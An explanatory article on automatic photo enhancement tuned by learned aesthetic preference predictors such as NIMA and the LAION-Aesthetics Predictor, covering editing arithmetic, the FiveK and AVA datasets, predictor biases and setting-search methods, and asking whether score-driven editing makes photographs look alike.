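# Automatic photo enhancement tuned to predicted human preference, and whether it makes photographs look alike

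## What automatic enhancement changes, and what a single look would mean

In automatic photo enhancement, software chooses and applies adjustments to a photograph's brightness, contrast, colour or detail. A system that does this while keeping the scene the same is called an enhancement pipeline. Older pipelines follow fixed rules. Many newer ones learn from photographs that professionals have retouched, and some choose the settings that score highest on a preference predictor, a model trained on people's ratings or choices. Its output, the preference score, estimates how much people will like an image. If one such score guides the editing of many photographs, they may come to share a look, which is a combination of brightness, contrast, colour and detail that makes pictures of different scenes resemble one another. Whether that would be a loss depends on what the settings do to a picture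 and which pictures are compared.

### What the editing controls do to the pixels

In the common 8-bit format, each pixel of a photograph holds three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Leaving colour aside for now, we can follow five pixels in an underexposed photograph of a person in a field under a bright sky.

| Adjustment | Coat | Grass | Face | Wall | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
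| None | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| Brightness, +40 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 130 | 240 |
| Gain of 1.3, then +40 | 53 | 79 | 105 | 157 | 255 (300 before clipping) |
| Contrast stretch to 0–255 | 0 | 27 | 54 | 107 | 255 |
| Exposure, +1 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 180 | 255 (400 before clipping) |
| Contrast, S-shaped curve | 1 | 9 | 23 | 71 | 227 |
| Shadow lift | 15 | 37 | 56 | 90 | 200 |
| Gamma of 0.4 | 70 | 108 | 133 | 168 | 231 |

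The simplest controls add to or multiply each pixel value. In *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!*, a tutorial for the OpenCV programming library, Huamán writes them as g = αf + β, where f is the old pixel value, g the new one, β the brightness shift and α the gain, a simple form of contrast. Adding 40 preserves the differences between tones but leaves nothing darker than 50, so the picture looks slightly hazy. Huamán corrects a real underexposed photograph with α = 1.3 and β = 40, and the clouds lose their detail. In the table, the same settings would put the cloud pixel at 300, but the format stops at 255, so every part of the sky that started above about 165 becomes the same flat white. A gamma correction, 255 × (f/255)^γ with γ below 1, lifts the dark tones most and cannot push any value past 255.

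*Exposure* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2018) defines an exposure change as multiplication by 2 to the power E, so raising E by one doubles every value. Its system does this to raw sensor data, in which the numbers are proportional to light. The table applies it to the finished pixels only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The system's contrast control uses an S-shaped curve that darkens tones below the middle and brightens those above it. That is the wrong adjustment for this photograph, because it darkens the face from 50 to 23.

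The shadows and highlights sliders control the brightness of the darker and lighter areas of a photo, according to *Adjust light*, Adobe's help page for the photo editor Lightroom. Fstoppers' *Shining Light on the Lightroom Histogram* found that the highlights slider changes mainly the brightest third of the tones, while the shadows slider changes slightly more than the darker half. The shadow lift in the table, a formula that Hu and colleagues recovered from an Instagram filter, changes only values in the bottom third.

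Increasing saturation has a visible effect only where a pixel already has some colour. At full strength, Hu and colleagues' saturation control changes a dull brown pixel with red, green and blue values of 120, 100 and 80 to roughly 120, 85 and 50, keeping the largest value the same and lowering the other two. Their formula increases saturation most in muted colours of medium brightness and leaves black unchanged.

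### Three ways to choose the settings

A fixed rule needs no examples of good photographs. The usual one, histogram stretching, moves the darkest pixel to 0 and the brightest to 255 and spaces the others in proportion. In the table it multiplies the gaps between tones by 255/190, or about 1.34, but the face only brightens from 50 to 54 because the cloud was already bright. Stretching would change nothing if the frame contained even one black pixel and one white pixel. It can also do too much, for example by adding black to a foggy morning scene that had none. In *Learning Photographic Global Tonal Adjustment* (2011), Bychkovsky, Paris and colleagues made the same criticism of the automatic tools of the day, which could not distinguish deliberately dark or bright scenes from ordinary ones and handled backlight poorly.

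Their alternative was to train a program to imitate professionals, by showing it many photographs before and after retouching and having it predict the edit for a new one. No suitable collection existed, so they built MIT-Adobe FiveK, which holds 5,000 unprocessed photographs from SLR cameras. Five photography students from an art school each retouched all 5,000 in Lightroom.

One of their results shows that Retoucher C, one of the five, did not treat every photograph the same way. They rescaled the lightness of every photograph to run from 0 to 100 and measured how far various predictions were from C's versions. The unadjusted photographs were off by 16.3 units. Applying C's average tone curve to all of them reduced the error only to 13.2, whereas the best method that adapted to each photograph reduced it to 4.7. A difference of 2.3 is about the smallest that people notice. Chandakkar and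 Li (2017), in *A Structured Approach to Predicting Image Enhancement Parameters*, likewise argue that there is no average adjustment to rely on, since each image may need a different kind of change.

Software that imitates professional edits reached ordinary users soon afterwards. In 2017, Adobe said Lightroom's new Auto button compared a photograph with "tens of thousands of professionally edited photos" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Lightroom CC Ecosystem Gets Better AI 'Auto' and More in Dec 2017*, 2017). The button now sets exposure, contrast, highlights, shadows, whites, blacks, saturation and vibrance, according to Adobe's *Apply Auto settings* (updated June 2026).

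Maximising a preference score needs no target edit. The pipeline tries settings, scores the results with a preference predictor, and adjusts the settings to raise the score. Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *Introducing NIMA*, described a Google model of this sort that guides brightness, highlights and shadows. They called such models "reasonable, though imperfect, proxies for human taste". Imitation reproduces the habits of particular retouchers, who can be named and whose work can be inspected, whereas maximising a score reproduces whatever the predictor has learned from a crowd of raters. The pipeline will move towards any look that the predictor scores highly, including looks that no retoucher ever produced.

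Hu and colleagues' system falls between the two. It also optimizes a learned score, but that score measures how closely a result resembles a collection of retouched photographs, which the user can supply.

### Five experts and five valid results

Bychkovsky and colleagues gave all five retouchers the same software and the same brief, a visually pleasing result "akin to a postcard", but the results differ. One photograph in the paper has a sunset mood in one version and plain daylight in another, and its caption includes the line "There is no single good answer". The file records how much light reached the sensor, but the retoucher has to decide whether the picture is about the warmth of the evening or the detail in the foreground. All five versions meet the brief, so none is an error in the way that a burnt-out sky is.

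Across the whole collection, on a colour scale where black and white are 100 apart, a retouched version differs from the original by 5.5 on average and from another retoucher's version by 3.3. The retouchers therefore agreed on much of the correction, and their average difference is only slightly more than the eye can detect, though on some photographs it reaches 23.5. They also don't represent five independent tastes, because retouchers C and E worked so similarly that a model trained only on E's edits predicted C's quite well. In *Beyond the Piece of Cardboard*, a talk on the same project, Paris attributed about 95 per cent of the retouchers' adjustments to brightness and contrast, and 80 to 90 per cent to brightness alone, so they differ mostly in how light or dark they like a picture.

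Training on several valid edits of the same photo can produce a result that matches none of them. Hu and colleagues give the example of a black-and-white apple that retouchers colour red half the time and green the other half. A network that minimises its average squared error will make the apple yellow. Researchers have usually avoided this problem by using only one retoucher's edits. Bychkovsky and colleagues picked Retoucher C for their tests because viewers had ranked C's work highly, and later researchers did the same. *Image Enhancement Based on Pigment Representation* (2025) still treats C's version as the correct one. Some papers, such as *Deep Bilateral Learning for Real-Time Image Enhancement* (2017), report errors for each of the five retouchers separately. But a method that reproduced Retoucher E's edits perfectly would get a mediocre score on the standard test, which compares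 results with C's edits.

### Narrowing in three senses

Narrowing here means a fall in the variety of looks, and people who worry about it may have different things in mind.

Testing whether enhancement makes different photographs look alike requires the same set of photographs before and after, and a few numbers that describe a look. Hu and colleagues use the mean luminance (a weighted brightness) of the pixels, twice the variance of that luminance as a measure of contrast, and the mean saturation. If these numbers vary less across the set after enhancement, the photographs have become more alike on those measures. The comparison has to use the enhanced photographs rather than the settings, because applying the same adjustment to every photograph can preserve their differences, while applying different adjustments can remove them. For example, adding 40 to the brightness of two portraits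 with means of 60 and 130 leaves them 70 apart, but adding 70 to only the darker one gives them the same mean brightness.

Hu and colleagues report that the luminance distribution of their results overlaps with expert C's by 71.3 per cent. The incomplete overlap could mean that their results have a narrower range than the expert's, a wider one, or one of the same width in a different place.

An enhancement pipeline whose only input is the photograph gives every user the same result. How much their choices would vary if they could choose for themselves still has to be measured. In *Controllable Image Enhancement*, Kim and Lee (2022) had 30 people rate enhanced versions of 40 photographs, and ratings rose markedly when people could first pick their favourite of five versions. Part of that rise would appear even if everyone had identical taste, since the best of five usually beats one drawn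 at random. The spread of choices is better evidence that tastes differ. On average, only 0.8 of the five versions went unchosen. But people who hardly care which version they get would also scatter their choices, and Kim and Lee describe users as ambivalent and apt to change their minds.

Repeated choices by the same people would separate stable differences in taste from indifference, which a pooled vote cannot do. The human study for *ATune* (2026), a system that retouches through an image editor's controls, collected 9,253 votes from 157 raters and reports the share that went to each method. If 60 per cent of votes favour one edit, the other 40 per cent may come from the same people every time or from different people on each photograph. A single treatment fails a definite group of users only in the first case. One would also have to know how many people keep the automatic result, because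 a default that most people alter does little to make photographs look alike. In *Adjust photo brightness*, Adobe invites users to fine-tune the result of the Auto button by hand.

The common look may also shift over time. If each release of an editor rendered skies a little darker and faces a little brighter than the last, the photographs from any one year could be as varied as ever while older ways of rendering a scene dropped out of use. This would be hard to detect in published photographs, because cameras, subjects and fashions change as well. A clean test would run the same originals through versions of the software from different dates and record both the average look and how widely the results vary around it. FiveK nearly allows this already. *StarEnhancer* (2021) lists three automatically retouched versions of each photograph that come with the collection, adds another made with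 what was then the latest Lightroom, and uses such versions as separate styles to learn from. Comparing them would give a first measure of drift.

### Removing faults and removing variety

Some of the variety in unedited photographs comes from mistakes, so a fall in variety is not necessarily a harm. Suppose the brightness that photographers intended varies across a collection with a standard deviation of 30, and exposure errors add independent variation with a standard deviation of 40. Their variances add, so the unedited files have a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50. Correcting the errors perfectly reduces this to 30, making the photographs 40 per cent less varied in brightness without removing any intended variation. A pipeline that reduces it further, to 15, also halves the spread in brightness that the photographers intended.

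Measuring harm therefore requires estimating that 30. Several exposures of one scene help with the other part, since a good pipeline should make them look more alike. For different scenes, the spread among expert edits of the same photographs is a workable yardstick, though a conservative one if the experts were all aiming for a postcard look.

The camera's records also help to tell a dark scene from a badly exposed one. Bychkovsky and colleagues estimate the light in the scene as the median pixel intensity times the square of the aperture number, divided by the product of exposure time and sensor gain (ISO). Suppose two files have the same median of 50, but one was shot at f/2, 1/30 of a second and ISO 1600, and the other at f/8, 1/500 and ISO 100. By this formula, the second scene was over 4,000 times as bright, so its darkness is probably a mistake, while the first file shows a night scene.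 A pipeline that uses only pixel values lacks this information.

Treating unfamiliar photographs cautiously also has a drawback. Paris recommends a learning method that applies the average adjustment from its training set, rather than exaggerating, when a picture is unlike any in that set. He shows a night photograph that the system failed to identify as one, and observes that the result does nothing wrong. This is a sensible protection against ugly edits, but it gives the average treatment to the photographs least like the rest. Camera data also can't show whether a photographer underexposed a sunlit street on purpose, because a careless photographer would have produced the same file.

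## How a model learns to predict which photographs people like

NIMA (Neural Image Assessment), a 2017 model from Google, is a simple preference predictor trained on viewers' ratings of photographs. Its training data matter as much as its design because many later predictors were trained on the same ratings.

### Marks from a photography contest

AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) is a collection of about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website whose members enter themed contests and mark the entries from 1 to 10 (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012). Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210. AVA includes the number of votes for every mark, which gives each photograph's rating distribution (the share of voters who chose each mark) as well as its average mark.

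Votes for one photograph typically have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an average of 210 votes is precise, with a standard error of only about 0.1. It is less clear what the averages measure, because voters were judging how well an entry met its theme. The contests with unusually low marks included "Despair", "Fear", "Pain" and "Shadows", which averaged between 4.79 and 4.95. Murray and colleagues suggest that negative themes lower the marks. A model that receives only the pixels gets no information about whether a picture is dark because the contest asked for shadows, so it can learn only that pictures of that kind get lower marks.

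### A classifier with ten outputs

In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) began with an image classifier, a network that outputs a probability for each kind of object a picture might show. They replaced its last layer with ten outputs, one for each mark. The softmax function makes the ten numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1, so they form a predicted rating distribution. The preference score is the average of this distribution, calculated by multiplying each mark by its predicted share and adding the results.

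The classifier had already learned to recognise objects using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Talebi and Milanfar then trained the whole network on AVA, adjusting the old layers a tenth as fast as the new one, and held back a fifth of the photographs for testing. The training software shrinks every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and feeds the network a random 224-by-224 square from the result. The shrinking preserves overall tone and colour but removes most fine detail.

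Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the network gave to the correct answers. That suits objects, but marks have an order: if everyone gave a photograph 5 or 6, predicting some 7s is a smaller mistake than predicting some 10s. Talebi and Milanfar therefore used the earth mover's distance, which treats the two distributions as heaps of earth and measures the work of turning one into the other:

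EMD = [ (1/N) × Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|^r ]^(1/r)

Here N is the number of marks (ten), P(k) is the share of people who gave mark k or lower, Q(k) is the share the network predicted, and the sum runs over all ten marks. In training, r is 2, which penalises large gaps between P(k) and Q(k) more heavily.

Suppose half the voters gave a photograph a 5 and the other half gave it a 6. Two predictions each assign 40% of the votes to 5 and 40% to 6, but one wrongly assigns the remaining 20% to 7 and the other wrongly assigns it to 10.

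| Share at or below mark | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction with some 7s | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction with some 10s | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Both predictions have a cross-entropy of 0.92. For the prediction with some 7s, the cumulative shares differ from the voters' by 0.1 and 0.2, so the earth mover's distance is √((0.01 + 0.04)/10), or about 0.07. The prediction with some 10s has one gap of 0.1 and four of 0.2, so its distance is √(0.17/10), or about 0.13. Training with the earth mover's distance as the loss therefore corrects the prediction with some 10s more strongly.

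### How often NIMA agrees with people

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same photographs agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best version of NIMA reached 0.612 between its predicted average scores and the voters' actual averages. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, NIMA would put two randomly chosen photographs in the same order as the voters about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

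NIMA is much worse at predicting how much people disagree about a photograph. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual spread of votes was 0.218. By the same conversion, NIMA would correctly identify the more divisive of two photographs about 57 per cent of the time.

On the test photographs, the average earth mover's distance, measured with r set to 1, was 0.050. Multiplied by the ten marks, this means that the average predicted vote would have to move only half a mark to match the real votes. The result is less impressive than it looks, because most AVA photographs average close to 5.5 and a network can get fairly near the real votes by predicting a typical distribution every time. Talebi and Milanfar note that models trained on AVA do tend to stay close to 5.5.

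NIMA also sorted photographs into good and poor, with the dividing line at a score of 5, and was right 81.5 per cent of the time. *Image Aesthetic Assessment* (Deng, Loy and Tang, 2016) gives the ratio of good to poor photographs in AVA as about 12 to 5, so a program that labelled every photograph good would be right about 71 per cent of the time. The first classifier that AVA's creators built did worse than this, at 66.7 per cent.

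### What an average leaves out

Here are two invented photographs with 100 votes each.

| Mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour at sunset | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 34 | 34 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked figure | 4 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The harbour and the masked figure both average exactly 5.5, but their standard deviations are 1.0 and 2.3, both realistic for AVA. Only 2 people gave the harbour 8 or more, while 22 gave the masked figure 8 or more and another 22 gave it 3 or less. A predictor that learns only averages would score the two pictures equally. If the harbour's average rose to 5.7, the predictor would rank it higher, even though many more people would still love the masked figure.

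AVA contains a real photograph much like the masked figure. It was entered in a contest called "Faceless" and averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, a standard deviation of 2.3. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny, while others may have found it rude. When Murray and colleagues looked through photographs with similar averages, they found that those with a wide spread of votes more often had an unconventional style or subject than those with a narrow spread, which more often followed convention. They judged this by eye, without counting, but it fits the idea that unusual pictures divide people, which an average score doesn't show.

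NIMA predicts a whole distribution of marks, so in principle an editing program could look for pictures that some people would love. But the program would be relying on NIMA's weakest prediction, and in practice people use the distribution's average. *AesDistill* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses this average to judge enhanced photographs.

### The predictors in use now

NIMA has several more accurate successors. The non-profit LAION released one, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, in 2022. It builds on CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a small additional network turns that list into a score. The additional network can be small because CLIP's numbers already hold much of the information needed to predict the score. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.700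 on AVA from a linear readout of one CLIP network, and only 0.710 from a more flexible readout.

LIQE (2023) also uses CLIP. It compares patches of a picture with phrases that describe five levels of quality, from bad to excellent, and averages the levels, weighting each by how well its phrase fits. It is designed to measure technical quality, such as blur, noise and compression damage, and Xu and colleagues use it that way. KonIQ-10k is a collection of photographs rated for technical quality. After training on ratings of that kind, NIMA reaches a rank correlation of 0.859 on KonIQ-10k, LIQE 0.928 and Q-Align 0.940, according to *LLaVA-Assessor* (2026).

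Q-Align (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Q-ALIGN*, 2024) is a language model that accepts images, trained to describe a photograph's aesthetics with one of five words: bad, poor, fair, good or excellent. The words count as 1 to 5, and the photograph's score is their average, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. For one photograph, the probabilities were 0.163 for excellent, 0.766 for good, 0.069 for fair and 0.002 for poor, so its score was 4.09.

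Those probabilities are a poor guide to how people's ratings would divide, even though they look like a rating distribution. For training, Wu and colleagues converted each photograph's average mark into a single word, so the model had no data on the spread of votes. If it splits the probability between "good" and "fair", that probably reflects uncertainty about the average mark.

Predicting technical quality is also a different task from predicting appeal. When Wu and colleagues trained the language model on three collections of technical ratings, the rank correlation between its scores and AVA averages fell from 0.352 before any training to 0.208. An enhancement pipeline that raises a technical score may therefore produce a cleaner photograph that people like no better than the original.

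ArtiMuse (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is another language model that accepts images. It learns to write critiques before learning to give marks from 0 to 100. The table compares the five models on AVA, using figures from Wu and colleagues for the first four and from Cao and colleagues for ArtiMuse. All five were trained on AVA for this test, although the public versions of the LAION predictor and LIQE were trained on other data, either in addition to AVA or instead of it. The last column uses the same bell-curve conversion as before.

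| Predictor | Rank correlation with AVA averages | Pairs in the same order as voters |
|---|---|---|
| NIMA | 0.612 | about 72% |
| LAION predictor | 0.721 | about 76% |
| LIQE | 0.776 | about 79% |
| Q-Align | 0.822 | about 81% |
| ArtiMuse | 0.827 | about 82% |

Ma, Shui and colleagues (*HPSv3*, 2025) built HPSv3 (Human Preference Score, version 3) mainly for generated images. They showed people two pictures for the same text description and asked which they preferred. The model gives the pictures scores r₁ and r₂, and predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. The model also outputs an uncertainty for each score, which moves doubtful predictions towards 50 per cent. Adding the uncertainty only slightly raised the share of pairs it predicted correctly on the main test, from 76.3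 to 76.9 per cent.

On the same test, the LAION predictor chose correctly in 59.9 per cent of pairs. It was at a slight disadvantage because people also judged how well each picture matched the text, which the predictor doesn't receive. HPSv3's score of 76.9 per cent doesn't measure how well it would choose between two edits of one photograph. About 95 per cent of the pictures in its collection came from image generators, and two pictures generated from the same text can differ in everything from pose to background.

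The field still depends heavily on AVA for judging photographs. Xu and colleagues scored enhanced photographs with twelve aesthetic predictors, and by their own list, ten were trained wholly or partly on AVA. If all twelve agree that one enhancement method beats another, that is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve separate panels of people, because the predictors may share mistakes learned from the DPChallenge votes.

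### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

Much of what is known about the preferences a predictor learns comes from *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), which audited the LAION predictor and traced how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built it. About 60 per cent of the predictor's training images came from AVA. Another 34 per cent came from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active supplied 87 per cent of the ratings. The last 6 per cent were logos and similar images rated by 18 volunteers.

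Most images in those two smaller collections were rated by just one person. One person's rating can easily differ from a crowd's average by more than a point, yet in training it counted as much as an AVA average of about 200 votes. The AVA voters used an English-language website between 2006 and 2012, and the Simulacra raters were mostly Western and mostly AI developers or enthusiasts, according to that collection's documentation. Schuhmann chose the network design and data mix by looking at the results and keeping what he liked best.

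Taylor and colleagues then examined the predictor's scores on three collections: about 1.2 billion captioned images from the web, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 images, mostly of modern Western art, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. They treated 6.5 as a high score because researchers often use it as a cut-off for choosing training images.

In the web collection, words for women appeared in the captions of high-scoring images more often than chance would predict, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. Words for Christians, Hindus and Buddhists were also over-represented, and words for Jews and Muslims were under-represented. However, captions are only a rough guide to what the predictor responds to. If captions that mention women tend to accompany professional portraits, the predictor may be responding to the lighting rather than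 the subject.

The differences between kinds of art are large.

| Collection and group | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Met, European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 of 2,289 |
| Met, Photographs | 5.40 | 15 of 6,685 |
| Met, Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 of 30,597 |
| Met, Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 of 6,191 |
| Met, Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 of 13,054 |
| Met, Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0 of 30,011 |
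| WikiArt, Impressionism | 5.89 | 646 of 13,060 |
| WikiArt, Realism | 5.87 | 634 of 10,733 |
| WikiArt, Cubism | 5.50 | 12 of 2,235 |
| WikiArt, Pop Art | 5.05 | 2 of 1,483 |
| WikiArt, Abstract Expressionism | 4.96 | 0 of 2,782 |

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher, and 60 of those were Japanese woodblock prints. In WikiArt, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39 per cent of all images but 73 per cent of the high-scoring images. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, but to only one of Picasso's 762.

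Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a preference for realism and for Western taste. The evidence for realism is stronger, because the WikiArt comparison is mostly between Western works. The museum departments differ in the kinds of objects they hold as well as in where those objects come from. Contest voters might give a catalogue photograph of a Greek vase a low score because it is a plain picture of an object, regardless of who made the vase. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the gap.

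How much this affects photo enhancement depends on how a pipeline uses the score. Suppose a predictor adds half a point to every landscape. If a pipeline compares several edits of one landscape, each gets the same half point, so the bonus doesn't change which edit scores highest. The result can change if the predictor also favours a certain way of rendering a landscape. Taylor and colleagues could not detect that kind of bias because they scored existing pictures without varying their tone or colour.

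A predictor's preference for certain subjects matters when the predictor is used to select training data. To add good photographs to HPSv3's collection, Ma and colleagues gathered pictures from the internet and kept the 10 per cent in each category that an earlier aesthetic predictor rated highest. Choosing within categories stopped landscapes from crowding out product photographs, but the selection within each category still depended on the older predictor's ratings.

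### How much taste people share

AVA's voters agree enough for a model to predict a photograph's average mark, but the average hides their differences. The standard deviation of the votes on a photograph is typically 1.43, which means that two random voters differ by about 1.6 marks on average. Some of that difference reflects taste, and some comes from strict or generous marking or from hurried votes. AVA gives only the number of votes for each mark, so researchers cannot use it to separate these causes.

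Testing a model on ratings from a different crowd can show how closely one crowd's average taste matches another's. Cao and colleagues trained Q-Align on the AVA collection alone, tested it on other collections, and compared it with versions trained directly on each of those.

| Test collection | Who gave the ratings | Trained on AVA only | Trained on the test collection's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
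| PARA (photographs) | Non-experts | 0.694 | 0.913 |
| FLICKR-AES (photographs) | Non-experts | 0.643 | 0.798 |
| ArtiMuse-10K (photographs, paintings, design, generated images) | Professional experts | 0.337 | 0.551 |

The AVA-trained model was not trained on any ratings from the PARA or FLICKR-AES crowds, yet its predictions had rank correlations of 0.64 or more with their average ratings. This is good evidence that different groups of non-experts have fairly similar taste in photographs. The correlation with expert ratings was only 0.34, but the expert collection also contains paintings and graphic design, which AVA lacks, so the drop does not measure how much amateur and professional taste differ. Part of the drop comes from the expert collection being harder to predict, since even a model trained on the experts' own ratings reached only 0.551.

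Agreement between raters can also come from the way researchers recruit them. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of pictures, and the artists agreed with one another about 80 per cent of the time. Candidate raters then had to match the artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone whose taste matches the artists' 90 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of passing, while someone who matches them 60 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance.

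Between 9 and 19 of the successful applicants then judged each pair, and only pairs on which their confidence exceeded 95 per cent went into training. This removes careless raters and accidental clicks, but also people with unusual taste and pairs on which reasonable people differ. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5 per cent, up from 59.9 per cent in the previous version of their collection. They present the rise as a sign of reliability, but some of it may be because the new raters were more alike.

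### Contrast, brightness and colour

An enhancement pipeline needs a model that predicts how much more or less people will like a photograph when it is made brighter, more contrasty or more colourful. AVA is poorly suited to training such a model because its photographs are finished contest entries. If entries with strong contrast earn high marks, the reason may be the contrast, or it may be that skilled photographers both choose better subjects and finish their pictures with more contrast. A predictor learns the association either way. Talebi and Milanfar found that NIMA tends to give higher scores to photographs with high contrast and boosted detail, so a pipeline that adjusts editing controls to raise the NIMA score may increase both.

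Better evidence comes from people comparing versions of one picture. TID2013, a collection from Tampere in Finland, contains 25 clean images, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five levels. In each trial, people saw the clean image and chose the better of two distorted versions. Every distorted image appeared in nine comparisons, and its score is the number of times people chose it.

Most distortions, such as noise and blur, lower the score steadily as they get stronger, but changes in contrast affect it differently. In the example that Talebi and Milanfar reproduce, the three versions with reduced contrast scored 5.67, 4.83 and 3.88, while the two with increased contrast scored 6.80 and 6.69. Viewers therefore preferred increased contrast to reduced contrast, even with the original in front of them. This is only one picture, and the original was not among the versions being compared, so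 the scores do not show that viewers preferred extra contrast to the original. People may also have agreed less about the stronger increase, because its scores varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.29 against 0.10 for the mildest reduction.

The evidence is thinner for brightness and colourfulness. Talebi and Milanfar concluded from NIMA's rankings of landscapes and skies that tone and colour palette matter alongside the subject, but they were comparing different scenes. Brightness needs a proper experiment more than any other setting, because the five retouchers of the FiveK collection differed mainly in how light or dark they liked a picture. If ordinary viewers differ in the same way, an average score will describe individual preferences least well for brightness, the setting that changes a photograph most.

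## Searching for the settings that score highest on one photograph

A program can look for the highest-scoring settings for one photograph either by trying many combinations and keeping the best, or by starting from the unedited photograph and repeatedly making small changes to the settings in whichever direction raises the score.

### Trying every combination

Talebi and Milanfar used NIMA to choose the settings of a filter that adjusts detail, shadows and brightness. They made 726 versions of each photograph, using every combination of 6 levels of detail, 11 of shadow and 11 of brightness, and kept the one with the highest score. They called the chosen settings "aesthetically near-optimal", which means near-optimal by NIMA's score, since they showed example pictures but did not ask viewers to rate them. They observed that photographs with high contrast and boosted detail tend to get higher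 scores from NIMA and higher votes in AVA, so the winning version is likely to have more contrast and detail.

This search always finds the highest-scoring of the 726 versions, although settings between two levels may score higher. It also works with any editor, because it needs only the finished pictures. But it is slow. The version of NIMA they used took about 86 milliseconds per picture on their graphics card, so scoring all 726 took about a minute, not counting the time to make them. Faster hardware helps, but every extra control multiplies the number of versions to score. Eight controls with 11 levels each have 214 million combinations, which would take seven months to score at the same speed.

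When there is only one control to adjust, trying every value takes little computation. Talebi and Milanfar added the same amount of noise to several pictures and used a version of NIMA trained on TID2013 to choose how strongly to smooth each one. The highest-scoring strength differed from picture to picture, and relatively smooth scenes got more smoothing than a textured one. Using the same strength for all of them would have blurred some pictures or left noise in others.

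Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of versions tested. Chandakkar and Li observed that good settings are not scattered at random across the possible range, so they trained a model to predict promising ones from the photograph and scored only those. *Relative Learning from Web Images for Content-adaptive Enhancement* (2017) describes a program that finds the 100 most similar pictures in a collection and uses their scores to decide which settings to try. The program makes between 150 and 250 versions and shows the user the one with the highest score.

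*PhotoAgent* (Yao, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model that accepts images suggests edits. The program tries short sequences of these edits on reduced copies of the photograph, returning more often to those that have scored well. It then applies the best few edits at full size and keeps the top result only if it scores higher than the current picture. Using reduced copies saves time, but at a quarter of the full resolution, the top-scoring edit was the same as at full resolution in only 75 per cent of cases.

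Increasing the number of trial sequences per round from 5 to 20 lengthened the search from about 60 seconds to about 250 and raised one predictor's score from 3.98 to 4.18 out of 5. The search maximises a total that includes this predictor's score, so the increase is not evidence that people would like the pictures more. In a separate study, 20 people cast 540 votes among four systems, and PhotoAgent received 42 per cent. But PhotoAgent can also add things to a scene, such as a sun in a dim sky, so the votes do not measure changes of tone and colour alone.

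### Following the slope

Talebi and Milanfar noted that scoring so many versions limits real-time use, and that using derivatives would be more efficient where the editor has them. A derivative measures how fast the score rises or falls as one setting changes. Since the predictor is a neural network, a program can work backwards through its calculations and find the derivative for every setting in one pass, so handling eight settings takes little more computation than handling three. But the program must also work backwards through the editor's calculations, which ordinary editing software does not allow.

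*NICER* (Fischer, Kobs and Hotho, 2020) solved the problem by training a second network to imitate an editor. This network has six photographic controls (contrast, saturation, brightness, shadows, highlights and exposure) and two artistic ones, which change local detail and remove haze. For the photographic controls, Fischer and colleagues took 2,500 FiveK originals and used the free editor GIMP to make two versions of each photograph per control, at −100 and +100 per cent. The network learned to reproduce these versions from the originals. Each training example changed only one control, but in use the network has to apply several at once and at intermediate strengths. Fischer and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that such networks interpolate correctly.

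An imitation network's output can still differ from the real editor's. NICER avoids this problem by using the network's output as the finished photograph, but a program that copies the settings into real software may get a different picture from the one it scored. In *Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Photo Finishing Tuning*, for example, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for settings that would match a target image rather than raise a preference score. Searching through an imitation network left about a hundred times as much squared error as their own method, which worked on the editor directly.

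Another option is to estimate the slopes by moving the real editor's sliders slightly and measuring what changes. *ATune* does this with at most 50 trial renders of a reduced copy, taking a median of 42 seconds per photograph. A trained model first sets target values for 13 measured attributes, such as brightness and haze, and the search then tries to reach those targets rather than maximise a preference score. *ATune* uses the LIQE predictor only in the first stage, where the user chooses which percentile of the training collection's LIQE scores the photograph should match.

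NICER takes 1.36 seconds to enhance a photograph of 1920 by 1080 pixels. By default, it makes 50 small changes to the settings using a copy of 224 by 224 pixels, then applies the final settings to the full photograph.

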